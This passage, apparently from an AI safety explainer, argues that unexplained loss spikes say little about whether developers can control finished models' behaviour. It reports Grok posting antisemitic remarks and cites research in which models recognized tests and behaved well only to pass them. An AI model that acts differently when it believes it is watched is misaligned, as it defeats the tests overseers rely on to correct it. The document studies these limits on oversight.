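Developers who cannot explain why a run failed may also be unable to control what a successful run produces. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another of the supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares make the general argument that engineers who grow AIs without understanding them have far less ability to shape the AIs' behavior: "Lack of understanding constrains engineering." When developers demand a new ability, a simple optimizer adjusts billions of numbers until it finds a solution that mostly works, without any engineer designing it.

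MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* makes the same case from the behaviour of finished models. It says developers can at best "use trial-and-error and patch local issues". Its main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks after it was told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Musk complained that changing the instructions had not solved the problem, and that its source was in the underlying model. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and was eventually told not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects.

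Much of what happened in the large training runs can also be described as trial and error. The K2-Horizon developers got their stuck flagship model training again by going back further in the run and retrying, and DeepSeek found remedies that it could not fully explain. These cases are good evidence that developers do not fully understand how their models train.

But it does not follow that they cannot control the finished model. As Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue, knowing how the growing process works is different from knowing how the resulting AI works. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they write that someone who knew everything about the parameters and gradient descent would still be perplexed when an AI did something unintended. They compare explaining an AI in those terms to explaining a car's differential with quantum physics, which is correct but at the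 wrong level.

If that is right, explaining every loss spike would not give developers control over behaviour either. OpenAI's engineers fully explained the bug in torch.sum, but they learned nothing from it about how GPT-4.5 would treat its users. By the same reasoning, an unexplained spike is only weak evidence about what a model will do. The argument that developers lack control over finished models needs evidence from finished models, which most of MIRI's examples provide, and it would be just as strong if every training run had been smooth.

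### The reply that engineering often works ahead of theory

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), no AI company disputes that its systems are mysterious, but the companies argue that people don't need to fully understand a technology to tame or trust it.

This has some historical support. The commenter on Soares's essay cites the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published data on wings was wrong. They tested over two hundred wings and wing sections in a wind tunnel and had made over a thousand glides by the end of 1902, before adding an engine. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, compares guardrails for AI to safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests. It says the British government is also asking for deeper theory, including an explanation of why scaling laws take the form they do.

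In training stability, engineering is ahead of theory. Warmup, gradient clipping and QK norm all help, and developers used warmup for years before anyone could convincingly explain why it works. According to the comment, mistakes in training code usually just make a model worse. Experienced researchers have often found that a working system contained several errors that partly cancelled each other out.

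AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That may be too strong, since people shaped dogs' temperament through selective breeding for thousands of years without any theory of genetics. However, breeders worked slowly, could watch the animals for years, and did not have to worry that a dog would recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

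The Wright brothers and the breeders could measure what they cared about and recover from most of their failures. Both conditions hold for loss spikes, because a developer sees the loss at every step and can reload a checkpoint. Neither condition is guaranteed for the dispositions of a very capable model, which may be hard to observe and may cause irreversible harm once people are using the model. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference when they say that nobody should count on finding the simple solution in time. If developers need decades of failed attempts, they have to be able to recover from each one.

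Measurements also help only if someone can interpret them. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a warning that came before OceanGate's submersible imploded. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, sensors showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull, but nobody at the company recognized it as an emergency. The GPT-4.5 team faced a milder version of this problem, since about half of the measurements that looked bad turned out to be harmless. They could investigate each one because they knew what a healthy loss curve looked like, but nobody has an equivalent reference for a healthy disposition in a model.

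### Control of the run, the loss and the model

The failed runs show most directly how well developers can control the optimization itself, meaning whether the loss keeps falling. This control is partial. Developers cannot reliably prevent loss spikes or predict when they will occur, but they can usually detect and undo them.

Developers seem to control the final loss better than you would expect from the number of spikes. OpenAI's team said that GPT-4.5's loss matched their scaling laws despite the crashes. The four K2-Horizon models that trained on the same tokens followed almost the same curve relative to their final losses, although one model needed 43 rollbacks and another needed only one. This evidence is somewhat biased toward successful runs, because a developer whose run fell short of its forecast has little reason to publish the gap.

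Neither kind of control extends to a model's abilities. OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The 3.7-billion-parameter model in the K2-Horizon family temporarily dropped 28 points on a test of knowledge and reasoning without a spike in the loss.

The loss measures dispositions even less directly. If a model had an unwanted tendency that affected one token in a million and raised the loss on that token by 5 nats, the average loss would rise by 0.000005 nats. The normal step-to-step variation in the K2-Horizon flagship was about 0.012 nats, 2,400 times as much. A tendency that matched something in the training text would lower the loss. Instability gives developers a reason to investigate, but a model can acquire an unwanted disposition during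 a run that looks normal.

Developers do influence dispositions, but indirectly. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) says that alignment methods change the training data, which changes the path of the optimizer, which determines the model's internal structure and therefore how it behaves in new situations. Developers choose the data and can test the behaviour, but they know little about the steps in between. The commenter on Soares's essay, who is otherwise critical of him, argues that experience will tend to correct a model's false beliefs about the world, but there may be nothing to correct a distorted version of human values.

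Testing may also become less reliable. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to degrade further as the loss falls, and expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. MIRI cites research in which models recognized a test and behaved well to pass it.

More direct control may be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, in which a Llama model of 8 billion parameters chose 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. The researchers found strong activity in parts of the network associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. When they suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. They had found and removed a cause inside the model, which most developers did not manage to do for their loss spikes. But this was one wrong answer in a small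 model, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

Unexplained instability could still matter for dispositions because developers who roll back and try again are choosing between slightly different models, almost entirely by the loss. None of the developers in the table reports having checked whether this affected the model's behaviour. Researchers could test it with little compute by training several copies of a small model from one checkpoint, provoking a spike and a rollback in half of them, and continuing until all the losses matched. They would then give every copy the same behavioural tests. If the two groups differed by more than copies with different random seeds normally do, a spike would matter for a model's behaviour even after its loss had fully recovered.
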